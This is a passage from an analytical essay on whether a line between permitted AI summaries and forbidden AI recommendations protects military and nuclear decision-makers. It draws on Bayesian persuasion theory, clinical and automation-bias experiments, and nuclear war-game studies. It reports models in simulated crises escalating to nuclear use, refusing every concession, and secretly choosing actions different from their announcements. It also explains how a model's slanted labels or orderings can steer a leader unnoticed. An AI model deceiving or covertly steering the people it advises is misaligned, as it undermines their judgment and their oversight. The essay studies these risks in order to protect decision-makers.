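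If the functional line had applied to this campaign, it would have allowed Claude's summaries, but the ranked targets would have been in dispute. The line also applies only to language models. Defense One points out that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than language models, so specialized software may have done much of the ranking. A commander who sees output from both on one screen has little reason to care which program produced it. The number of such commanders is growing. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) gives a senior Pentagon official's count of the system's users.

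### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southeastern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade.

According to preliminary findings that The New York Times (2026) reported in March, the mistake happened because officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. This did not require AI, and a former senior defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti also blamed human analysts. They said planners would have chosen the base in advance from a list compiled over decades, whereas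 the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake.

Later reporting found failures in how information reached people. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike, but the note went unheeded and the systems involved did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

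If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the problem and people overrode the warning. The number of sites could help explain why. The target database holds thousands, planners had added hundreds more in the preceding weeks, and a person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the staff. When a large share of entries are old, a warning about age appears so often that it hardly distinguishes one site from another. The search experiments also suggest that warnings help only partly, even for volunteers who have fifteen minutes and are not under wartime pressure.

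The strongest claim that AI contributed came in October. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that a Bloomberg investigation found that Pentagon investigators had identified over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The article does not specify which program people relied on, or for what. It also reports that the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the November elections. According to a CNN article in Egypt Independent, an independent body had submitted its findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years.

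Agahi cites Minab as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. Several accounts agree that nobody had properly checked the intelligence, but no public finding establishes that Maven or Claude put the school on the list, ranked it, or wrote an assessment of it. Albergotti's sources ruled out AI in March, but that was long before October's reported findings, so their confidence doesn't settle the question either.

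### Whether a summary can avoid ranking

For some outputs, adding prioritization to the forbidden list would close the gap in the line between allowed and forbidden functions. The model could then summarize but not rank. A rule can forbid a model to send alerts, attach labels such as "urgent", or number reports by importance, and an inspector could easily tell whether the model had done any of these.

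A summary ranks reports by the order in which it presents them. If it opens with a fuelling order and ends with an announced exercise, a commander who is interrupted after three sentences has read only what was ranked highest. A summary also ranks reports by how much space it gives each one and by which ones it omits. A page that covers ten of several hundred reports has in effect applied a threshold and dropped everything below it. A model can't avoid this, because any summary has to leave something out.

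Fixed formats can take some of this influence away from the model. The officer's command could require in advance that every page list events in the order they happened, use the same headings in the same sequence, or alternate evidence for an attack with evidence for an exercise, as in the arrangement that removed the effect in the search experiments. A chronological page may put the one report that matters at the bottom, and alternation, like a forced search for contrary evidence, can make the weaker explanation look stronger than it is. But the commander would know how the page was ordered and could allow for it, which he cannot do when the model has chosen the order for reasons nobody can inspect. The model would still choose what to include under each heading.

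A ban on prioritization could therefore make matters worse in one respect. The officer still needs to know what to read first, and if she may not ask for a ranked list, she will treat the order of the summary as one. The commander can dispute the stated weight in an open ranking, like the one in the table of five reports, but he probably won't notice the same judgment when it is only implied by the order of a paragraph.

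## Why selecting information can have the same effect as recommending

Search, summary and ranking change what a leader sees, but not what he can do or what is at stake. Kamenica (2019) calls this kind of influence persuasion, as distinct from changing people's incentives or making an action easier to carry out. In the standard economic theory of persuasion, whoever controls the information can change the decision even when the decision-maker is rational and knows how the information came about.

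The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction, while the judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full result. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that most defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

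### A warning label

The same arithmetic applies to an invented nuclear warning case. An adversary's missile brigades sometimes leave their garrisons, and the leader knows that one movement in five is preparation for an attack and the rest are exercises, so his prior probability of an attack is 0.2. He will raise the alert if the probability reaches 0.5, which makes sense if he considers a missed attack and a false alarm equally bad.

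A signal is anything he learns that is more likely in one situation than in the other. After receiving it, he uses Bayes' rule to calculate a revised probability, called the posterior. Among all cases where that signal would appear, the posterior is the share in which the adversary is preparing an attack.

His assistant, a language model, reads the reports and attaches one of two labels, "preparing" or "exercise". It gives no advice. It attaches "preparing" to every real preparation and also to a share q of the harmless exercises. In 1,000 movements there are 200 real preparations and 800 exercises. If q is 0.1, the label appears 280 times, on 200 real preparations and 80 exercises, so the posterior is 200/280, or about 71%. In general,

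posterior = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

| q | "Preparing" labels per 1,000 movements | Share of those that are real | Alerts if the leader knows q | Alerts if he thinks the label is never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 280 | 71% | 280 | 280 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 50% | 400 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 440 | 45% | 0 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 33% | 0 | 600 |

On the prior alone, the leader would never raise the alert, and with full information he would raise it 20% of the time. With a label that is wrong about a quarter of exercises, he raises it 40% of the time, even though he knows exactly how often the label is wrong. If the label is wrong about more than a quarter of exercises (q > 0.25), a leader who knows q ignores it.

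The leader's beliefs are still right on average. He is 50% sure of an attack in 40% of cases and certain there is none in the other 60%, which averages to his prior of 20%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule places no other restriction on the beliefs a sender can produce. His action changes because he raises the alert only when his belief in an attack reaches a threshold. An alarmist assistant loses nothing by making him certain that a movement is harmless, since he would not have raised the alert anyway, and doing so makes the "preparing" label credible enough to act on.

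At q = 0.25 the assistant also doesn't help the leader by his own standard. In 1,000 movements, it prevents him from missing any of the 200 attack preparations he would otherwise have missed, but it leads him to raise 200 false alarms, and he considers the two mistakes equally bad. A perfectly accurate label would have prevented both.

When the leader's default is to wait, an assistant biased toward calm can keep its influence however strong the bias is, whereas one biased toward alarm loses its influence if it exaggerates too much. Suppose the assistant labels every exercise correctly but also labels half of the real preparations "exercise". The leader then raises the alert in 100 movements instead of 200. Knowing about the bias doesn't help him much, because a movement labeled "exercise" still has only a 100 in 900, or 11%, chance of being a real preparation. Even if the assistant labeled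 every movement "exercise", that chance would rise only to 20%, and he would still do nothing.

### From labels to recommendations

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that any scheme for supplying information has an equivalent made up only of recommended actions, which the receiver is always willing to follow. They do this by renaming the messages.

Suppose the assistant writes fuller summaries instead of labels. In 1,000 movements, it reports "missiles fuelling" 100 times, and 90 of those are real preparations. It reports "brigade dispersed" 150 times, of which 90 are real, and "convoys moving" 40 times, of which 20 are real. All its other summaries correctly describe exercises. The leader raises the alert after any of these three reports, because the chance of an attack is 90%, 60% and 50% respectively.

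Suppose the model replaces those three summaries with "Raise the alert" and every other summary with "Do not raise it". When the leader receives "Raise the alert", he knows that it replaced one of the three summaries, but not which one. The chance of an attack is 200 in 290, or 69%, so he follows the recommendation and raises the alert in the same 290 movements as before. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because an average of probabilities that are all at least 50% is also at least 50%.

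Renaming works in the other direction too. If the assistant recommended an alert in those 290 movements, a programmer could change the words "Raise the alert" to "preparing" and a leader who reasoned this way would do just what he did before. The functional line would prohibit one version of this assistant and could permit the other, provided that the label counted as summary. (If it counted as assessment, the line wouldn't settle the matter.)

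Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, a survey of the wider field, call the condition on the recommendations obedience. A recommendation is obedient if the person who receives it, taking into account what it reveals, can do no better by choosing something else. In the warning case this comes down to one inequality. Let a be the share of real preparations in which the leader raises the alert and e the share of exercises in which he does. He is willing to follow if

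0.2 × a ≥ 0.8 × e

The alert rate during exercises can therefore be at most a quarter of the rate during real preparations. If the leader reasons correctly and has no other source of information, selecting information can produce any pair of rates within that limit and none outside it.

The two versions do leave him with different degrees of certainty. He is 90% sure after "missiles fuelling" and 69% sure after "Raise the alert". If a reassuring report arrives an hour later, he might rightly keep the alert in the first case and cancel it in the second. The proof covers only a single decision, and a summary is more useful than a bare recommendation for later ones.

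### An assistant that wants nothing

A language model that labels troop movements can steer the leader's decision without anyone intending it. Unlike the prosecutor in the original example, the model presumably has no preference about whether the leader raises the alert. The theory of persuasion still applies, because the posterior depends only on how often each label appears in each situation, not on the reason for those frequencies. If training has led the model to label a quarter of exercises "preparing", the leader raises the alert 40% of the time, just as he would if a general who wanted more alerts had chosen that figure.

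Bergemann and Morris allow for this case. They distinguish a literal reading of the theory, in which somebody designs the information, from a metaphorical one, in which an analyst imagines a designer to work out which outcomes are possible. The set of possible outcomes doesn't depend on what the designer wants. The designer doesn't need to know the truth either. In their example, a doctor picks a diagnostic test without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

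The theory assumes commitment, meaning that the sender fixes the scheme in advance and can't change it or hide a result afterward. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this is a strong assumption about people. It fits a model better than a human aide, because a given version with fixed instructions has fairly stable tendencies, as Peters and Chin-Yee's retests suggest. But an update can change q overnight, and a leader who had learned to discount the old version would discount the new one by the wrong amount.

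Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a deliberate persuader who can't commit to a reporting rule never gains more from a rational reader than one who can. For a leader who understands his source, 40% is therefore the upper limit.

### When the leader misjudges the source

Most leaders would not know q. The last column of the table shows the results for a leader who takes the label at face value and raises the alert every time it appears, so there is no ceiling on how often he raises it. At q = 0.5 he raises it in 600 movements out of 1,000, and 400 of those are exercises. Telling him q would stop this, but he would then ignore the real warnings too, so lowering q is the better remedy.

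In theory, forbidding the assistant to write anything false does not change the outcome. The assistant can correctly write "exercise" for 600 of the 800 exercises and write nothing about the other 200 or the 200 real preparations. A leader who knows this scheme will infer a 50% chance of attack whenever the assistant writes nothing, and will raise the alert in the same 400 cases.

In laboratory experiments, people follow this theory only roughly. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, had volunteers play sender and receiver in a game with two possible states and a threshold for action, like the warning case. They varied how firmly the sender had to keep to an announced scheme, and whether the sender could misreport the state or only conceal it. Both sides mostly responded in the direction the theory predicts, but not by the predicted amounts. With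 full commitment, senders who could only conceal conveyed more information than senders who could misreport, although the theory predicts no difference. One apparent reason is that some senders failed to exploit their commitment power and behaved as if they had none. A ban on false statements may therefore help when people write the summaries. It is unclear whether it would help when a model writes them, since a model's biases don't come from failing to see an advantage.

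Fréchette and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which receivers trusted unverifiable messages too much and were not suspicious enough when the sender withheld information. The second mistake would reverse the danger in the silent scheme, because a leader who inferred nothing from silence would stay at 20% and miss all 200 real preparations.

Many people also give too little weight to the prior, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models it with a rule from the economist David Grether that reduces the prior's weight. The leader's prior of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. If he gives it half weight, which in this rule means taking the square root of the odds, they become 1 to 2. He will then act on a "preparing" label up to q = 0.5, even if he knows q, and the ceiling on alerts rises from 40% to 60%.

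The same paper reports that a sender facing such a receiver does strictly better by disclosing information in two steps instead of one, and does worse if the receiver overweights the prior. Leaders in a long crisis read several pages a day, so a slant that could not influence them in one page might do so over a series.

The renaming proof can also fail when people reason mistakenly. It assumes that someone who would act on any one of three summaries would also act on being told only that one of the three was true. This holds for people who follow Bayes' rule but may not hold for others. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) re-examines the result for people who make systematic errors.

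### Wording beyond the information

In the basic theory, a message's effect depends only on how it is linked to the facts, so "preparing" and "getting ready to strike" have the same effect if they are used in the same situations. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a framing that stays the same whatever the facts are shifts the receiver's starting belief, and the signal then updates that belief. The shift caused by the framing need not follow Bayes' rule.

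A small change in presentation can have an abrupt effect. Suppose q is 0.3, so that a leader with a prior of 0.2 reaches 45% on seeing "preparing" and does nothing. If the heading "Threat update" on every page raises his starting belief to 0.25, he reaches 53% and raises the alert in 44% of movements instead of none. The five-point shift in his starting belief is invented, but the jump follows from his threshold for acting. Dütting and colleagues prove that under a fixed signaling scheme the sender's payoff is generally a discontinuous function of the receiver's starting belief. Their trial concerned slogans for a clothing brand, with language models standing in for customers, so it does not estimate how much a heading would change a head of government's beliefs.

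### What weakens the equivalence

The warning case assumes that the leader's threshold is exactly 0.5 and that the persuader knows it, but real leaders don't announce their thresholds. A leader with a threshold of 0.6 would never act on the label with q = 0.25, even in the 200 real preparations, while a leader with a threshold of 0.3 would act on it every time. A single recommendation can't reproduce both reactions unless it is conditional, such as "Raise the alert if you would act on even odds." That is nearly the same as reporting a 50% chance of attack, and it leaves the leader to judge which mistake is worse. Anyone who follows a plain "Raise the alert" accepts the recommender's judgment instead. Supporters of the functional line therefore have a point, because information and advice have different effects among people with different values.

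Other sources also reduce the assistant's influence, if they are truly independent of it. Suppose the leader has a human source who is right 70% of the time, whether the movement is a preparation or an exercise. A warning from this source alone raises his estimate of the chance of preparation only to 37%, which is below the threshold for acting. But when the assistant's label is "preparing" and the human source reports an exercise, his estimate falls to 30% and he doesn't act. With q at 0.25, alerts fall from 40% of movements to 20%, but the leader now misses 60 of the 200 real preparations. If the assistant can't see what the human source reported, no labeling scheme can raise alerts above about 29%.

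An assistant that could see the human source's report could get back to 40% by labeling exercises "preparing" more often when the source had raised suspicion and less often when the source had been reassuring. Bergemann and Morris find the same thing in an example about a firm deciding whether to invest. A private source that was right 60% of the time left the government's influence over the firm unchanged, because the firm would not have acted on such a weak source alone. More accurate sources reduced that influence, and it vanished when the firm knew the truth. Giving the model every report would therefore remove some of the protection that a second source provides. A model that leans toward agreeing with alarming reports would produce a similar pattern even if no one intended it.

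In a conversation, an officer's questions reveal what she already suspects, which may give the model more influence over her decision. In Bergemann and Morris's example, asking the firm what it knew gave the government no more influence when the firm had only two choices, but it did when the firm had a smaller investment as a third choice. A leader who can disperse all, some or none of the bombers also has three choices.

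The theory covers long texts as well as labels, but someone must be able to state how often each text would appear in each situation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the exact calculation intractable when the signals are free-form text, and no leader could know q for a page of prose that he will see once. He would have to judge the page by its contents, which include details he can check, such as a date that doesn't fit or a source he distrusts. Those details also bear on decisions the assistant's designers never considered, such as whether to telephone the other capital. A one-word label has no such details, so it is the closest of all permitted outputs to a recommendation.

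Finally, the equivalence covers only the actions people take, and it holds only for people who treat a recommendation as evidence. The recommendation "Raise the alert" may also put pressure on a leader, who might have to explain later why he rejected it. The table can help separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of the evidence. At q = 0.5, a leader who knows the error rate should ignore the assistant, whether its output is "preparing" or "Raise the alert". If he ignores the label but follows the recommendation half the time, he raises the alert in 300 movements out of 1,000, and none of those alerts comes from the information. Only experiments with people can measure how many such alerts a recommendation would cause.

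## What an explicit recommendation adds

The best case for the functional line depends on a recommendation having an effect beyond that of the evidence it carries. Researchers have measured something close to this effect in medical settings and online surveys, but apparently never with people who advise on nuclear forces.

### From description to endorsement

Several kinds of statement lie between "this happened" and "do this", and the reader has to accept something more with each one. The sentences below could all appear in a briefing on the same missile brigades.

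| Step | Example sentence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Two missile brigades left their garrisons on Tuesday." | Only the selection and wording of the facts |
| Assessment | "They are probably preparing an attack." | A probability, which depends partly on beliefs about the adversary |
| Option list | "The bombers can stay, disperse tonight or disperse tomorrow." | A judgment of which actions deserve consideration |
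| Consequences | "If they disperse tonight, more would survive an attack, but the other side would probably raise its alert." | A forecast for each action, and a choice of which effects to mention |
| Ranking | "Dispersing tonight is better than waiting." | A view of how bad each outcome would be |
| Endorsement | "Disperse the bombers tonight." | A call to act |

Ranking and endorsement both count as recommendation, so the functional line clearly forbids only those two steps.

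Ranking changes the most, because it requires a judgment about how bad each outcome would be, as well as facts and forecasts. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of an attack at 20%, agree that dispersal would save the bombers, and expect it to add 10 percentage points to the chance that the other side escalates. The first adviser considers losing the bombers and provoking an escalation equally bad, at 10 points of harm each. By her ratings, dispersal avoids 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of expected harm and adds 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she would disperse. The second also rates losing the bombers at 10 points but rates the escalation at 30. By his ratings, dispersal avoids 2 points and adds 3, so he would wait. A reader told only "Disperse the bombers tonight" gets the first adviser's conclusion without the numbers behind it.

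*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI and responsibility, makes the same point in general terms and adds that purely descriptive systems aren't neutral either. Still, a president has to answer for how he weighs a lost bomber fleet against a wider war, which is a good reason to keep that weighing out of a model's output wherever possible.

### What a list of options leaves out

A list of options can leave only one sensible choice without anyone recommending it. People usually credit the best-known complaint about this to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, who joked that officials would offer a president a choice of nuclear war, surrender or the present policy.

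A list written in good faith can also steer the reader by leaving options out. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare measurement of this. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, each with a short list of actions, and the researchers asked eight language models to recommend one of them. The researchers then repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, and let the models propose other actions.

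The models rejected every listed option in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear subjects. On arms control, where the only options were to cooperate or not, they rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on conditions. The researchers acknowledge that their lists did not include consulting allies, signaling privately or asking for more information, any of which a leader might want most early in a crisis.

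The omissions were smaller than these counts suggest. For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one of the two reviewers judged that the closest listed option was the one that model usually chose anyway. Most of the alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to one. In a real confrontation, though, much of the diplomacy can depend on a condition. An adversary would see "disperse the bombers" very differently from "disperse the bombers only if the missiles are fuelled, and tell the other capital so."

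A longer list of options can help a leader who has overlooked something, and forbidding option lists altogether would remove that help. Under the functional line as it stands, an inspector would have no basis for objecting to a model that never listed a telephone call as an option.

### An instruction and a flag

The most direct evidence that an explicit recommendation has an effect of its own comes from a web experiment on mental health emergencies. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in distress, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers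 randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African American, and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

One group got no machine advice. The other four got advice from a language model that was either even-handed or biased, in one of two styles. The researchers had trained the biased model to suggest the police much more often for African American or Muslim men. In the prescriptive style, participants saw "our model thinks you should call for police help". In the same cases, the descriptive style showed "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", and it showed no flag where the prescriptive style would have recommended medical help. Because the two styles matched case by case, the experiment comes close to testing the renaming argument.

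Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts responded differently to the groups of men. Clinicians who got biased instructions had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police when the man was African American, and 1.49 times when he was Muslim. With biased flags, neither difference was statistically significant. Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a message that favored calling the police raised the odds that the reader would do so.

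| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, even-handed model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, even-handed model | 1.57 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

If a clinician would have called the police in 40% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 implies about 65%, and one of 1.57 implies about 51%.

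Hammaad Adam's explanation, reported in MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, is that readers can interpret a description for themselves, while an instruction leaves little room for doubt. The results fit this explanation, and the clinicians' expertise didn't protect them from the biased instructions.

The experiment is an early result. It used GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards, and the whole message was one sentence. Participants read written cases online, with no patient waiting. The researchers also had to remove 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, compared with 15 from clinicians, so the clinicians' figures are more trustworthy. They analyzed each group separately, and the ranges of uncertainty around the racial disparities for instructions and flags overlap. The contrast in the table is firmer. For clinicians using the biased model, the range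 is 1.81 to 4.4 for instructions and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags, with no overlap.

Flags also had less effect than instructions when the model was unbiased. Non-experts barely responded to flags, and clinicians responded to them less than to instructions. Replacing instructions with flags would therefore probably reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags partly because they appeared so often. A subtler bias would not be noticeable in that way.

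For the functional line, the most important limitation is that the experiment did not test a summary. It compared an assessment, the flag "this man may be violent", with a recommendation, "call the police". The result supports drawing a line before recommendation, but it can't show that a summary of selected facts is harmless.

### Recommendations that helped

Later work in medicine gives less support to a ban. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The providers had limited time to decide whether each child needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. They worked either without AI, with a display that organized the patient's information, or with that display plus a recommendation. The researchers simulated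 the AI and occasionally made it wrong.

Providers made correct decisions more often with information and a recommendation than with no AI. With information alone, the improvement over no AI was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of AI support was not significant either, and 35 people are too few to show whether adding the recommendation helped. Opinions of the recommendations were polarized. Some providers used them to check their own decisions, while others thought they lacked nuance and could bias a doctor.

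These results are compatible with Adam and colleagues' if an endorsement mainly makes people follow a system more closely, which helps when the system is usually right. An emergency department can use the records of thousands of past patients to estimate how often a system is right. Nuclear crises are too rare for anyone to calculate a comparable rate, which is a reason to be more cautious about recommendations in nuclear advice than in medicine.

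*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports another medical simulation, in which physicians prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, then saw an AI's suggested doses. They changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. That is a large response from specialists who had already decided what to prescribe. But the simulation did not test a purely descriptive message, so a plain warning might have prompted some of those changes too.

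DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports a July 2026 study that suggests otherwise. An AI had wrongly sorted patients with a fictitious disease into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Doctors who then saw results contradicting the sorting still tended to trust the AI. If a label alone can have this effect, Adam and colleagues' results with flags may be too reassuring. But in at least one of the experiments the AI also recommended doses, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the label.

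When a recommendation arrives also matters. Mastrianni and colleagues review experiments in which non-experts under time pressure tended to stick with whatever came first. They adjusted less from a wrong machine prediction shown at the start, and revised their own first answer less when the advice came afterwards. An officer with twenty minutes might therefore treat "disperse the bombers" as her starting point if she reads it before the reports, but as one more opinion if she reads it after forming her own view.

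### Automation bias

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without the usual checking. It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. In its account, the American warship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

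Horowitz and Kahn's earlier *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (only city residents in the last two). Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing. The tendency to follow wrong advice varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little are overconfident.

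In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and education. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

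Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The published count of 516 is close to that, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer in those rounds would then count as rejecting good advice.

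Training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but the study can't prove it, partly because the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The results also may not apply to generals or presidential advisers. Still, the comparison suggests that automation bias is not fixed. There is also little sign that cadets deferred more to AI than to people, since they changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%).

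The research on automation bias, which supporters of the functional line often cite, doesn't fit their rule well. Participants were given an assessment, "That is an enemy aircraft", and nobody told them to fire. The experiments show that people accept some wrong assessments, but the line doesn't clearly forbid assessments. The experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, which are the errors one would expect from a summary that leaves something out. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, so people might check a summary least carefully after a week of accurate ones, even if it is wrong.

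### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

Some researchers propose tools that analyze the evidence without giving a verdict. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which may rule out unlikely options or suggest new hypotheses but does not necessarily recommend anything. The user picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. The officer could ask which reports support or contradict the hypothesis of an exercise, then ask the same about an attack. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) argues similarly for "pre-conclusive" tools, which help with the reasoning and leave the conclusion to the user.

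A 2024 test of the idea, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), used a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is usually written

weight = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The fraction divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an adversary cancels leave before 60% of attacks and 20% of exercises. The ratio is 3, and the weight, which is its base-10 logarithm, is about 0.48 in favor of an attack. If the adversary announces an exercise before 30% of attacks and 90% of exercises, the ratio is one third and the weight is about −0.48. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, their weights add up to zero, and the officer's estimate of the probability of an attack doesn't change.

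The researchers compared this approach with a system that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People using the evidence display were significantly less likely to neglect correct help than those who saw only explanations. This result is useful, but it does not address excessive trust in bad advice, the danger that most worries supporters of the line. Mastrianni and colleagues describe another encouraging experiment, on nutrition choices, in which people learned more from AI explanations without recommendations than from no AI. People who received recommendations after they had decided showed no such gain.

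Such a display would still contain a lot of judgment. Someone or something has to supply the 60% and the 20%, and for nuclear attacks there is no record from which to calculate them. An officer who adds the weights to her prior odds gets a probability of attack, so the display is an assessment split into parts. Its advantage is that she can question one part without discarding the rest.

She also has to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers judged an AI's verdicts on disputed claims, with the two underlying documents one click away on the same screen. In an earlier study the paper cites, where the sources were outside links, people clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. The workers in the 2026 study relied on the documents consistently and called them the most useful information they had. But they used the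 documents less often when the AI also gave an explanation in ordinary prose, and those who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations. A fluent summary might likewise lead her to use the underlying reports less, even if it contains no verdict.

### What models choose in simulated crises

The case for forbidding recommendations is stronger if models would give bad or erratic advice on nuclear matters. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the software replaced a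 choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six of eight, and its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 450 marks nuclear use and 1,000 all-out war. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because the accident rule raised its choice from a lower level. Since only particular scenarios had deadlines, Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features.

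The results of the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues are less alarming. In 76 of its scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. It can choose no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers put different countries in the same position, added sentences about threats to the state's survival to some versions, and asked every question five times. Including the scenarios on other nuclear subjects, they collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM.

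Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two players, or about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design. Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent who hit back, whereas the benchmark's models answered a single question. A staff officer's request is more like the benchmark, although a crisis that lasts two weeks is more like the game.

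Instability may be a stronger objection to machine recommendations than aggression. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would have no sign that the next answer might differ. The share of nuclear threats and use also varied by country, averaging about 10% across the models when they advised the United States and 31% when they advised North Korea. Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different doctrines, as Jensen and colleagues point out.

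None of this measures what models would do if a government used them. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. An earlier war game on a US-China crisis, which both papers discuss, did compare models with national security experts, and the models were more aggressive. Results also go out of date quickly because they apply to particular versions of the models.

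### Whether a summary would lean the same way

Neither the benchmark's models nor Payne's summarize anything. No published study appears to have tested whether a model that favors nuclear threats when it advises also writes more alarming summaries. Jensen and colleagues include open-ended questions and work with human decision-makers among their topics for future study.

Some of a model's tendencies in giving advice may carry over to its summaries, because the same training shapes both. A model that never chooses a concession might also give little space to a report that the other side has offered one. But a summary has to follow its source documents, which leaves the model much less freedom than a recommendation in a made-up scenario does. A model could also have a strong tendency to escalate in a game and an unrelated tendency to soften bad news when it summarizes a cable.

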